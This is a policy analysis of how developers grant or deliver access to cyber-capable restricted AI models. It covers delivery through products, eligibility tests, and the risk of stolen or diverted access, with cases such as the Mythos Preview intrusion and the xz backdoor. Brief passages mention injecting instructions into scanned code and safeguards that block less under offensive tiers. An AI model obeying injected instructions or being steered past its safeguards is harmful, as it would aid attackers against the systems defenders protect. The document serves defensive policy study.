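The company that runs the hospitals' patient portal needs to know where the portal's flaws are and how to fix them. It may not need access to a restricted model for this, because another organisation could run the model and pass on the results. A developer that delivered findings and patches this way could help thousands of defenders while letting only a few of them prompt the model.

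When Anthropic brought Mythos 5 into its code-scanning product in August 2026, it said the risk is highest when users have direct access to the model, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards harm. Anthropic said the risk is much lower if users can receive only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert.

A scanning product lets its user ask only what is wrong with a piece of code. Someone who can prompt the model freely can choose any target and keep asking. They can paste in a bank's code, ask what is wrong with it, ask for an exploit for the worst flaw, and then ask how to avoid the bank's alarms.

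Customers might still find ways round it, such as hiding instructions to the model in the code they supply. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to check that the model stays within its task, but it doesn't describe those measures.

### From a code scan to an open prompt

In Claude Security, a user at a company with an Enterprise plan picks a code repository for Mythos 5 to search. The user gets a list of suspected flaws, each with confidence and severity ratings and a suggested fix. To work on a fix, the user opens Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs whichever models the company already has. A customer without trusted access can therefore read Mythos's findings but has to use a public model to work on them. If the customer asks that model to prove a flaw is exploitable, the usual safeguards may block the request.

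A person must approve every patch. Anthropic has required this since it introduced the product in February. Fortune's *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs* (2026) noted at the time that applying fixes automatically could itself be dangerous. The regressions in Patch the Planet suggest this caution is sensible.

A company with nobody to read such a list could hire a security firm that offers a managed service. Under the terms of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, the firm's staff use Claude on the customer's behalf and review the finished work before handing it over. The customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output, but it can talk to the people who do. A hospital could ask them whether last night's odd login was a break-in, which a code scanner can't show. But every customer takes up staff time, so a managed service can't grow as fast as software.

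In a constrained product, a security company's software runs the model in the background for a fixed defensive task. Customers operate the software themselves but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic's example is a repair tool that suggests patches but gives the user no way to request an exploit. Anthropic accepts such products only under Defense Access, its lowest tier, and requires data retention.

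Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* describes similar tools from OpenAI. Daybreak Red Team (a product, not the Red tier) uses AI agents to look for ways to attack a web application and confirm any flaws. After a repair, it can test whether the exploit still works. OpenAI says it limits which applications the agents can reach. A companion tool, Defense Factory, prepares patches for engineers to review. So a constrained product can include some offensive work, as long as the company running it controls the target.

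An unconstrained product is any other product for customers, including one that lets them prompt the model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for these. Its caution makes sense because customers could do nearly as much with the model as an approved user, even though the security company, not Anthropic, would have chosen them.

Security companies need a separate approval for each service or product. They must explain how each one works and name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, and may remove a company that serves customers without permission. Reviewing a company's services is much less work than vetting each customer, but Anthropic has to trust the company to keep its customers away from the model.

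### Delivery to utilities and open-source projects

Anthropic launched two further programmes on 8 October, both for understaffed groups. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

The first, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that utilities already rely on. Its eleven founding partners include consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte, security companies such as CrowdStrike and Dragos, and equipment makers such as Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. The partners are meant to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. Operators depend on a small number of such providers to install patches, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic OSS Scanner cerca i bug nel codice open source*.

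A small water company could benefit from a restricted model's results without opening an account or hiring anyone to run the model. How much it benefits will depend on who uses the model on its behalf. An equipment maker can fix its product for every plant that uses it, while a consultancy can usually only install the fix or suggest ways to protect the equipment until one exists.

The programme is for operational technology, the controllers and networks that run physical plants. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) notes that known flaws in this equipment can stay open for years, and that finding more of them won't make it easier to stop a pump for repairs. Anthropic says critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) says it is unclear how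 the partners will test repairs without disrupting service, or who will pay for the computing.

The second programme, OSS Scanner, gives open-source projects free periodic scans. Maintainers receive the model's reports without anyone checking them first. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, reports that human review had slowed Anthropic's own scan of open-source code and that some maintainers had asked for everything the model found in their code, reviewed or not. Anthropic sent them thousands of unreviewed reports and then made this a regular service.

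To join, a core maintainer submits a description of the project and an isolated test environment through a public GitHub page. The maintainer can tell Anthropic which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, and can pause the reports or leave. The usual countdown to publication can begin only if Anthropic later confirms a finding.

In one test, Anthropic counted one false alarm among 97 findings, and another 11 were real but duplicated known problems or other findings, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). So about one report in eight would have given a maintainer nothing new to fix. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly liked reports with a working exploit, because an engineer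 can verify them at once. Daniel Stenberg's experience with curl was much worse, so maintainers can't assume that a good average will hold for their own project.

Anthropic intends the scanner for established projects whose maintainers already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This avoids overloading maintainers who are already behind, but a lone volunteer with a backlog is unlikely to qualify and needs someone else to sort through the findings. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes one such arrangement. People from Alpha-Omega ran Mythos-based scans on two Apache projects, and the foundation's security team analysed the results, which it considered specific and well reasoned. Apache has received money from Anthropic, but its account is still useful evidence that a project can benefit from Mythos when somebody else runs it.

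Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, announced in August, keeps OSS Scanner free, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). It gives credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers, starting with a few large pilot grants. Recipients can use the credits to patch flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in ways others can copy, or try designs that block whole classes of attack. The Next Web (2026) took the fund as a sign that patching is the bottleneck. But the credits pay for Claude, not for maintainers' time, so they will most help organisations that already have engineers to do the work.

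### Who may pass on a finding

Organisations without the model can learn from its users only if those users are free to share what they find. Glasswing's partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz, Anthropic said the partners themselves had pushed for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about attracting attackers if their involvement became public.

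In May 2026 Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings, tools, code and advice with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public. Lawmakers and other critics had argued that the restrictions could put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. Also in May, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. He also encouraged OpenAI and other competitors to take a similar approach.

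Gottheimer was right about warnings, but the partners' worry was also reasonable. Suppose a large bank finds a flaw in payment software that hundreds of small banks also use. If it tells them about the flaw before the vendor has a patch, one of them may well leak the details. Under the new terms, partners must still allow time for patching and withhold details that attackers could use. The large bank could therefore tell the small banks to block outside access to the software without explaining why.

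Anthropic allows its partners to share what they find but doesn't require them to, so a company could fix its own copy of an open-source library and tell nobody. Some partners do share. Quartz says that findings from large American banks have reached community and regional banks that don't have access to Mythos. If developers want the head start to help people outside the programme, they could require approved users to report flaws in other people's software to whoever can repair it.

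On 13 May, a bipartisan group of 35 House members asked the White House to plan for a flood of AI-generated vulnerability reports. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan* says they also wanted a framework for deciding which of the most sensitive findings, such as exploit code, to publish, which to share only with trusted defenders, and which to keep within government. Sharing findings only with trusted defenders would still require someone to decide who qualifies.

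### What can go wrong with results alone

Attackers can also use a report meant to help maintainers fix a flaw. If the report names the faulty line and explains the error, a weaker model may be able to work out the rest of the attack. OSS Scanner's reports also show how to reproduce the flaw, and maintainers get the first batch by email, so someone who broke into a maintainer's mailbox could find instructions for attacking software that nobody has patched yet. Leaving out the exploits would make a stolen report less dangerous but slower to check, and Arapov valued the exploits because they saved engineers time.

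A stolen report on a SaaS provider's portal is of little use once the provider has repaired the flaw, which can happen quickly, but a report on open-source code stays dangerous until users install the fix.

Developers also need to know whose code they are scanning, because the same abilities help attackers find weaknesses faster, as CyberScoop pointed out when Anthropic launched its scanner. Anthropic says Claude Security scans code the customer owns, and Anthropic's *Claude Security* adds that the product works only in repositories it has been invited to. But an invitation doesn't prove ownership, because a thief can put stolen code in a repository and anyone can copy an open-source project into one.

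A strict ownership test would also stop honest users from scanning code they rely on but don't own. The hospital portal, for example, contains an image library that belongs to neither the hospital nor the provider, but the provider has good reason to scan it. For private code, an AI developer could ask the company requesting the scan for evidence that it wrote the code or has a licence to inspect it. For open-source code, the developer could let anyone request a scan but send new findings only to the maintainers, although the provider would then have to wait for the maintainers to respond.

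Some defensive work doesn't fit into a product. The investigators at Hugging Face had to decide what to ask next based on what they had just learned. CERT Polska was studying a router system it didn't own, and found one of the flaws by combining a public patch with administrators' logs. A scanner for one's own code wouldn't have helped either team. Products can handle common jobs, such as checking flaws that outsiders report to a company, which OpenAI's Red Team tool can already do. But product makers can't anticipate every break-in, so incident responders and researchers have a much better claim to prompt the model than a company that only wants its code checked.

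Delivery through products also gives the companies that sell them considerable power. They decide which customers to serve and what to charge, and they can offer something that an unapproved competitor can't. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Glasswing and are now founding partners in the infrastructure programme. Smaller security firms can apply to run managed services, but by October these two companies had already had access to Mythos for six months.

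These companies are also attractive targets, because one of them may hold both an account for the model and details of unrepaired flaws at dozens of utilities. OKDIARIO's *Anthropic kept Mythos away from the public because it was too dangerous* relays a Bloomberg report from April that a small group of outsiders had got into Mythos Preview through a third-party vendor's environment. Anthropic confirmed it was investigating and said it had no evidence the intrusion had affected its own systems. The group was reportedly more curious than malicious, but an intruder who wanted to shut off a city's water would probably look for the customers' reports too. These companies should therefore keep the reports separate from the model account and delete the technical details once the customer has repaired the flaws.

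## Which criteria should decide who is eligible?

Scanning products and managed services can help many defenders, but incident responders, researchers and some others still need to prompt a restricted model themselves. A developer could judge these applicants by their sector, how many people depend on them, and whether they can fix the flaws they find. It could also consider how well they protect their own systems, what work they want to do, and whom they work for and where. An applicant will often qualify under some of these criteria but not others.

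Suppose four applicants ask for direct access:

- A small water utility serves 12,000 people. It has two IT staff, runs software it bought from vendors, and wants to investigate odd activity on its network.
- A payroll SaaS provider has 20,000 customers, which together employ a million people. It has its own programmers and security team, and wants to know which suspected flaws in its code are real.
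- A volunteer is the sole maintainer of a compression library that runs on several hundred million devices. She works on her own laptop and wants to check the flaws that other people report to her.
- A penetration-testing firm has 15 testers and protects its systems well. It wants to build exploits for authorised tests, and most of its income comes from a defence ministry and a police force.

All four applicants are honest and work in a country on good terms with the developer's. The table shows what would happen if the developer used only one test. The applicants and thresholds are invented, and no company decides in quite this way.

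| Test used alone | Water utility | Payroll provider | Library maintainer | Testing firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sector:** only government and critical infrastructure | Admitted | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| **Dependence:** an attack could harm at least 500,000 people | Refused | Admitted | Admitted | Refused |
| **Ability to fix:** can correct the code it would examine | Refused | Admitted | Admitted | Refused |
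| **Own security:** managed devices, background checks, phishing-resistant logins | Refused | Admitted | Refused | Admitted |
| **Task:** access matched to the work described | Lower tier | Lower tier | Lower tier | Higher tier |
| **Customers and jurisdiction:** few military, intelligence or police customers, and little risk that a government could force its way in | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Refused |

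The payroll provider does best and fails only the sector test. The utility passes the sector test and fails the next three.

### Sector

A sector test is easy to apply. For example, the developer can usually confirm that an organization is a water utility by checking a public register, without studying its software or staff.

A list of critical sectors is hard to apply to borderline cases. Payments count as critical infrastructure, but it is unclear whether a payroll provider that moves wages for 20,000 employers is part of the payment system. The provider would certainly claim to be. If the developer agrees, companies that make accounting software will soon ask for access too. If it refuses, an attack on the provider could leave a hospital unable to pay its nurses.

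OpenAI objected to this kind of choice in April 2026, when it expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company doesn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted to use clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and planned to automate them over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

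The objection is fair, but an identity check doesn't replace the sector test. All four applicants above could prove who they are, so the check wouldn't help a developer choose between them if it had room for only two. OpenAI also made a central choice in the same announcement by limiting GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model at the time, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. As long as any tier is limited, somebody has to rank the applicants. A published list of sectors at least lets a rejected company see the rule and challenge it.

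An organisation's sector is a better guide to whether it needs money and training than to whether it should be eligible. OpenAI used sector to direct support in September, when it offered water systems and community banks subsidised access.

### The number of people who depend on the applicant

Anthropic came closest to this test in June, when it estimated that a major attack on most of Project Glasswing's partners could affect more than 100 million people. At that threshold, only the volunteer maintainer among the four applicants would pass.

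The maintainer's reach is also the hardest to measure. The payroll provider can count its customers, but she gives her code away and may not know who uses it. A developer could estimate her reach from how often the library is downloaded and how many other projects include it. These figures are rough, and someone could inflate the downloads with a script, but they should be good enough to tell a library on hundreds of millions of devices from one that hardly anybody uses.

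A bigger objection is that a head count ignores how badly each person would suffer. Twelve thousand people without safe water are worse off than a million people who get their wages a day late. The developer could weigh severity as well as numbers, but it would then have to judge each service, and the test would seem much less objective.

Small utilities also fail the test every time. A shared body such as MS-ISAC could pass the test for them and send them warnings and training, but that does little for a utility that has an intruder on its network and needs someone to look at its logs immediately.

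### The ability to fix what the applicant finds

Vulnerabilities have been found much faster than they have been fixed this year, which is a good reason to prefer applicants who can change the code they examine. The payroll provider can do this immediately, and the maintainer can if she has the time.

However, a strict reading of the test excludes people who have done some of the most useful work. Max Justicz found a flaw in Ubuntu software that he couldn't change, and CERT Polska couldn't change the software on MikroTik's routers. Both reported what they found to someone who could.

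A developer could therefore accept applicants who can't fix flaws themselves but can report them to someone who can. But all four applicants would then pass, because the utility can report flaws to its vendor and the testing firm can report them to its clients. The looser test excludes only people who would neither fix nor report the flaws they find, and they would not admit this on an application.

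Past behaviour is better evidence than promises. An applicant who has reported ten flaws, eight of which vendors fixed, gives more reason for trust than one who promises to report everything. Newcomers have no such record, but they can build one with public models, which still help with much of this work. That route is slower, but I think the delay is acceptable when the restricted tool writes working exploits.

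### The security of the applicant's own systems

An account with access to a model that can write exploits is worth stealing, so a developer has good reason to ask how well an applicant protects its logins and machines. This criterion is the one most directly related to whether approving an applicant will help an attacker.

A strict security test also excludes some of the defenders with the greatest reach, because volunteers may lack the money or staff to pass it, even if their code badly needs attention. Among the four applicants, the maintainer has by far the greatest reach but fails, while the testing firm passes easily. In August, Anthropic said it was still extending access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, focusing on defenders of critical infrastructure who met strict security controls.

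The maintainer couldn't meet all of the controls even with more effort, because some of them depend on having an employer. She can buy a physical security key and keep a separate laptop for this work, but she can't run a background check on herself, and she has no IT department to manage the laptop.

Anthropic and OpenAI deal with this by setting fewer requirements for individuals and giving them less access. An open-source foundation could get its most important maintainers better tools by lending them managed laptops and applying on their behalf. This would take money and staff time, but far less than dealing with a compromised software library on several hundred million devices.

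Supporters of strict controls can reply that her reach also attracts attackers, who would target her model account as well as her code. They are right, so a developer shouldn't simply waive the test for her. The developer can instead separate the controls that protect the account from those that only prove the applicant is a company.

### The task

If eligibility depends on the applicant's task, the developer doesn't have to settle whether payroll belongs to the payment system. A water utility and a payroll provider might both need to find out how an intruder got in, and they would ask a model much the same things. The developer can give both the same access without deciding which is more important.

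The same reasoning applies inside a company. Anthropic advises organisations with several approvals to give each team only the tier its work requires. Under a sector test, all staff would be equally eligible because they share an employer.

The boundaries between tasks are also unclear. The maintainer may be allowed to confirm a flaw but not to build the exploit that would confirm it, and she will keep encountering this restriction. Still, it is easier to argue about a specific request than about the social importance of payroll. A developer that sees maintainers blocked on the same step every week can change the restriction.

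A more serious objection is that applicants describe their own tasks. A criminal can write "authorised penetration testing" on a form as easily as a real testing firm can. The classifiers provide some protection in the lower tier, since they interrupted nearly all of Anthropic's test attempts at multi-stage operations under Defense Access.

Safeguards provide much less protection in the higher tier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well in the same test under Red Team Access as it did with no safeguards, when it succeeded 67.6% of the time. The tier still blocks some of the most harmful actions, which the test may not have involved. But once a developer approves someone for offensive work, the developer relies mostly on having chosen the right person and on noticing misuse afterwards.

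An applicant's task is a good guide to how much access they need, but it can't show whether they are honest or help a developer decide whom to serve first.

### How *Asymmetry by Design* combines the tests

The year before Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the AISI-supported paper *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed a way to combine several of these tests. It is about "differential access", which means shaping who can use cyber-capable AI to give defenders an advantage over attackers. The paper criticises developers for looking mainly at how people could misuse a capability, without also asking whether important defenders could use it safely.

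It describes three approaches, which become stricter as models become more dangerous:

- **Promote Access** suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer releases them widely, or encourages defenders to adopt them through early access, discounts and technical help.
- **Manage Access** suits medium-risk capabilities, and some higher-risk ones. The developer sorts users into tiers, checks their identities and monitors what they do. This lets more defenders in than a flat ban would, but it is complicated to run and can widen the gap between rich and poor organisations.
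- **Deny by Default** is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as a system that would let a criminal gang attack like a well-funded state. Only a few defenders get direct access. Others might get help from whoever operates the model, for example through simulated attacks on their networks.

Strict eligibility criteria have a drawback that the paper calls an "offensive overhang". Attackers may steal a restricted model, build their own or use an open one, and defenders who were never allowed to try the technology will be less prepared for them.

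A developer first grades the model to choose an approach. The paper suggests a scale based on AISI's, from 0 for no cybersecurity skill to 6 for the skill of a well-resourced state. The model's highest grade in any area should determine its restrictions, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of work and 5 at another should be restricted as a 5.

According to the paper, the developer should then set a specific goal. A broad goal such as "fewer flaws in open-source software" could justify admitting almost anyone who works with code. A goal of finding flaws in code already in use would favour security researchers and organisations that scan on a large scale, while a goal of keeping flaws out of new code would favour programmers and the companies that make their tools.

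Next, the developer compares defenders on "criticality" and "maturity". Criticality is how much the digital world or essential services depend on a defender. It is close to the dependence test above, with some weight for sector. Maturity covers the defender's own security, which is also one of the tests above, as well as its compliance and whether it has the people and systems to use the tools.

Anyone who gets advanced capabilities should also meet a minimum standard. The paper suggests requiring moderate security, no history of malicious behaviour, no major regulatory violations, a way to oversee how staff use the model, and a record of resolving security incidents.

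This produces three priority groups. "Keystone Defenders", such as Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, score high on both characteristics. "Low-Maturity Critical Actors", which include many infrastructure operators, are important but poorly equipped. "Force Multipliers", such as independent researchers and universities, are less critical but can use the tools quickly to help others. The paper expects Force Multipliers to be among the first to lose access if a model suddenly becomes more dangerous, because they are numerous and hard to oversee.

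The paper also gives a sample set of tiers for Manage Access:

| | Examples | Access |
|---|---|---|
| **Tier 1** | Major operating-system and mobile developers, security product vendors, software suppliers | The full model with minimal safeguards, even for automating clearly malicious operations |
| **Tier 2** | Smaller vendors that secure critical infrastructure, startups, managed security providers, researchers | Fewer safeguards: a user could build a proof-of-concept exploit but not plan a detailed attack on a named target |
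| **Tier 3** | Everyone else | The ordinary model, with safeguards against dual-use work |

The payroll provider could argue that it belongs in Tier 1 as a software supplier, though it may be too small to count as a major one. The testing firm fits best in Tier 2. The water utility appears in neither tier, so it would fall into Tier 3, even though the paper treats similar organisations as a priority.

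The paper proposes helping utilities through the companies that supply and protect them, but it also argues that many utilities need a different kind of help. It reviews five well-known attacks on infrastructure and attributes all of them wholly or mostly to misconfiguration, or mistakes in how systems were set up. In 2021, for instance, attackers got into Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, through a remote-access system that didn't require a second proof of identity. In 2020, attackers reached Israeli water systems through remote controls that were open to the internet and had weak logins. A utility can correct such mistakes itself and doesn't need a model that writes exploits to find them.

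That answer doesn't work for the maintainer. Her software is highly critical and she has little maturity by the paper's definition, so she resembles the utility more than she resembles Apple. But she has no vendor that the developer could equip instead. Her criticality score also depends heavily on which of the suggested measures a developer picks. Measures such as revenue and market share would put her near zero, while others, such as the effect on software further down the supply chain, would rate her very highly.

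Another of the paper's proposals, letting vetted researchers use powerful tools inside a secure online workspace, might suit her better. If the developer runs the workspace, it can limit what leaves, and her laptop matters less. She would still need a secure login and would have to accept closer monitoring.

Tiered access also creates a competition problem, because a security vendor that reached Tier 1 partly by being large gets better tools than a Tier 2 startup that wants to sell to the same customers. The paper acknowledges that this may raise antitrust problems but leaves them for others to study. It also predicts that security researchers, who have long valued openness, will resist, and it advises developers to explain how they decide who gets access. These cautions are sensible, but an explanation won't do much for a startup that loses customers because its tools are worse.

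### Customers, jurisdiction and Anthropic's reasons for refusal

In October 2026 Anthropic published five kinds of reasons an organisation might not get access to its Cyber Verification Program. They are mostly about what could go wrong, and none is based on how many people depend on the applicant. *Asymmetry by Design* is mostly about which defenders would do the most good.

An organisation may be ineligible for Anthropic's programme if its main business falls outside cyber defence. Help Net Security lists security teams at ordinary businesses, nonprofits and universities among those that may qualify, so Anthropic can hardly mean to exclude the payroll provider, though a literal reading of the rule could. The rule makes more sense as a reason to reject a company that sells exploits or spyware.

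**Verification.** Anthropic must be able to confirm who an organisation is and what it does. An honest applicant can fail this test because it is new, small or private.

Anthropic considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that its access could be diverted or compelled. A government might, for example, order a company to hand over its login or to search a rival country's software for vulnerabilities, and even an honest company may have no legal way to refuse.

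The objection is that this punishes defenders for what their governments might do. A hospital in such a country also has patients to protect, and attackers may target it regardless of the country's foreign policy. The risk also extends beyond unfriendly states, since many governments can order companies to cooperate with investigations. Anthropic named no countries in October, so an applicant couldn't tell in advance whether its location would count against it.

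Even so, the hospital can't promise something its country's law forbids, and people elsewhere would suffer much of the harm if its government took over the account. A developer can reduce the unfairness by sending the hospital findings and patches, which give a government less to seize than open access to the model would. It can also judge the risk case by case, looking at an organisation's ownership, suppliers and operations in hostile countries, as *Asymmetry by Design* recommends. Being foreign needn't disqualify an organisation. The European Commission confirmed in June that Anthropic had invited ENISA to join Project Glasswing, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026).

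Anthropic said it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because there is a higher risk that they will pass on or repurpose the capability. It does not ban them, but its caution could count heavily against the testing firm.

The firm could fairly complain that armies and police forces also need protection. For example, a police database that holds witnesses' addresses needs security testing. It could add that Anthropic lets government red teams apply for Red Team Access in their own name, so the ministry's own testers might get access more easily than the outside firm it hires to do the same work.

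The difference arises because the developer knows who will use the model when a ministry applies, and can ask who approves each test. A contractor may pass its findings and tools to customers the developer has never checked. The developer could review the contracts, allowing a job to test the police force's own database but refusing one to build tools for the police to keep and use. This applies the task test, which again separates cases more precisely than a label for the whole organisation.

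The two approaches differ most on intelligence agencies. *Asymmetry by Design* names the US National Security Agency as an example of a Keystone Defender because it helps protect government networks. The agency also spies, and Anthropic's caution would clearly apply to firms that work mainly for it. The paper says little about how a developer could tell whether the agency was using the model to defend networks or to spy.

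The requirements rise with the level of access, so an applicant that fails to qualify for a high tier may still get a lower one. An applicant that asks for Red Team Access but qualifies only for Defense Access gets Defense Access while Anthropic reviews the rest of its request. Defense Access would let the testing firm analyze malware and respond to incidents on its own systems, but not do the work its clients pay for.

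By 2 December Anthropic had removed the list of reasons for rejecting applicants from its help page, though it may still apply them. The page now gives far more detail about the evidence each tier requires. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. This helps a firm that forgot to attach a certificate, but without the list, a firm rejected because of its country or customers may not realise that better paperwork won't change the answer.

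## How could wider access put the capability in attackers' hands?

Diversion happens when approved access, or what it produces, passes to someone the developer didn't approve. An employee might sell a login, or a thief might steal one without the company noticing. This can happen even if the company passed every eligibility test. Every approval therefore adds some risk of diversion, and the number of defenders a developer can safely admit depends on how large that risk is and how far the developer can reduce it.

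### What could leak

Someone who steals an approved account can use the model until the developer or the account's owner cuts them off. How much they can do depends on the account's access tier. Anthropic's classifiers block far less under Red Team Access than under Defense Access, so a red team's login would be far more useful to an attacker.

The flaws and exploits that approved users find can leak even if no outsider gains access to the model. A thief who copies a working exploit from a laptop doesn't need the model to use it, and nobody can revoke the copy. The exploit becomes less useful only as people install the patch for the flaw.

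The most serious loss would be the model's weights, the numbers a developer sets through training and needs to run the model. Anyone who had them and enough computing power could run the model privately and try to strip out its safeguards, and the developer couldn't switch it off. But approved users never receive the weights. They send requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and get answers back. Admitting 5,000 organisations instead of 50 therefore doesn't give anyone the weights, though a thief might still get them by breaking into those servers. (An approved user might also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.)

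### How access could be diverted

Stolen credentials are the best-documented route, although the evidence is about AI models in general. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports research by Google's threat intelligence group and its incident-response firm, Mandiant. The research describes criminals who break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI models at the victims' expense. Some steal access and others resell it. One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for what it says is unlimited use of the most advanced models. Google thinks Jet Night can profit at that price only by using stolen keys.

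An attacker who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel didn't cost much more. The cases aren't equivalent, because the stolen calls presumably served many customers with ordinary requests. But unless a restricted account had a spending cap, a thief could evidently spend enough through it within a day to run a serious search.

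A dishonest employee can misuse the model without stealing access, because they already have a valid login and an approved device. They may also know what the company monitors for. A background check can reveal a criminal record, but it can't predict that someone will get into debt or fall out with their employer two years later.

An attacker could also apply through a front company, which might do some real security work to look convincing. The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that operators linked to Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's capabilities. Alibaba did not immediately respond. A trusted-access application requires much more evidence than an ordinary account, but a well-funded intelligence service could probably supply a good deal of it.

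Even an honest company may have to hand over its access if its government orders it to. A careless contractor can also expose a model, for example by letting someone else use a work login.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating April's reported intrusion into Mythos Preview but little else, so it is unclear how anyone got in or what they did there.

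Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private group on the chat service Discord had used the model since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), also drawing on Bloomberg, adds that the group located the model partly from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April.

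The group apparently did nothing destructive. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group built simple websites to try the model. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

The vendors in question help Anthropic develop its models, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026). If Bloomberg's account is right, the outsiders got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so a stricter rule about which defenders to admit wouldn't have stopped them. The group's reported two weeks of continuous use are more relevant to the dispute over access. Anthropic had approved only about 50 organisations at that point, and on Bloomberg's account it still failed to cut the group off. It could find such use harder to notice among thousands of approved organisations.

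In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of copying a model through its outputs, none used a Mythos-class model or the public Fable models. That is mildly reassuring, but the report covers only notable cases that Anthropic caught, so someone who quietly used a stolen account wouldn't appear in it.

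### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft has run a form of trusted access, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), since 2008. It tells vetted security companies about flaws in its products shortly before it releases the patches, so that the companies can update their antivirus software and firewalls in time to block the first attacks.

In March 2012, code for exploiting a flaw in Windows' Remote Desktop feature appeared on a Chinese website within days of Microsoft releasing a patch. The code seemed to match material that Microsoft had given MAPP members. After investigating, Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security company, in May for breaking its confidentiality agreement. The code increased the risk to everyone who had not yet installed the patch.

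Another leak is suspected but not confirmed. In July 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, at about the time Microsoft was briefing MAPP members on them. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether information had leaked from the programme. The following month Microsoft confirmed that it had stopped sending demonstration exploit code to members in countries where companies must report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. Those members would instead get a written description when the patch came out.

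Microsoft's change addresses the problem of a compelled firm, since a member in such a country might have to choose between keeping its promise to Microsoft and obeying the law. It also shows that a developer can restrict members without expelling them, as Microsoft kept these companies in the programme but gave them less that an attacker could use.

### The patient contributor to xz

The person or group behind the xz backdoor got the authority they needed from the project's maintainer, without having to steal his account. An account in the name of Jia Tan began sending useful changes to the xz compression library in 2021. Other accounts pressed Lasse Collin, who maintained xz alone and had little time for it, to share the work. Many researchers suspect that the same people controlled all the accounts. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to release new versions.

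In February 2024 one of those versions contained a hidden back door that could have let its author run commands on some Linux machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed it about five weeks later, after investigating why logins on a test machine were slightly slower than usual. By then the bad versions had reached mostly test releases of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

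AI developers that rely on an applicant's past work run a risk, because somebody can build a good record in order to betray the people who trust it. Two years of careful programming is more effort than most criminals are likely to spend, but a state has the resources to do it.

Collin was honest, and approving him for a restricted model would have been reasonable, but he created a danger when he gave a new colleague the same authority. Developers should therefore approve named people and check again when a project or team adds someone. Anthropic limits its higher tiers to a named team, but Defense Access on a Team plan extends to anyone the company adds.

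### The chance of at least one leak

A simple calculation shows why the number of approved organisations matters. Suppose each has the same chance, *p*, of leaking its access in a given year, and that a leak at one makes a leak at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a particular organisation doesn't leak is 1 − *p*. To get the chance that none of *n* organisations leaks, we multiply 1 − *p* by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

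1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Nobody knows the true value of *p*, so the table is only illustrative.

| Yearly chance of a leak at each organisation | 50 organisations | 200 organisations | 5,000 organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5%** | 22% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| **0.1%** | 5% | 18% | 99% |
| **0.01%** | 0.5% | 2% | 39% |

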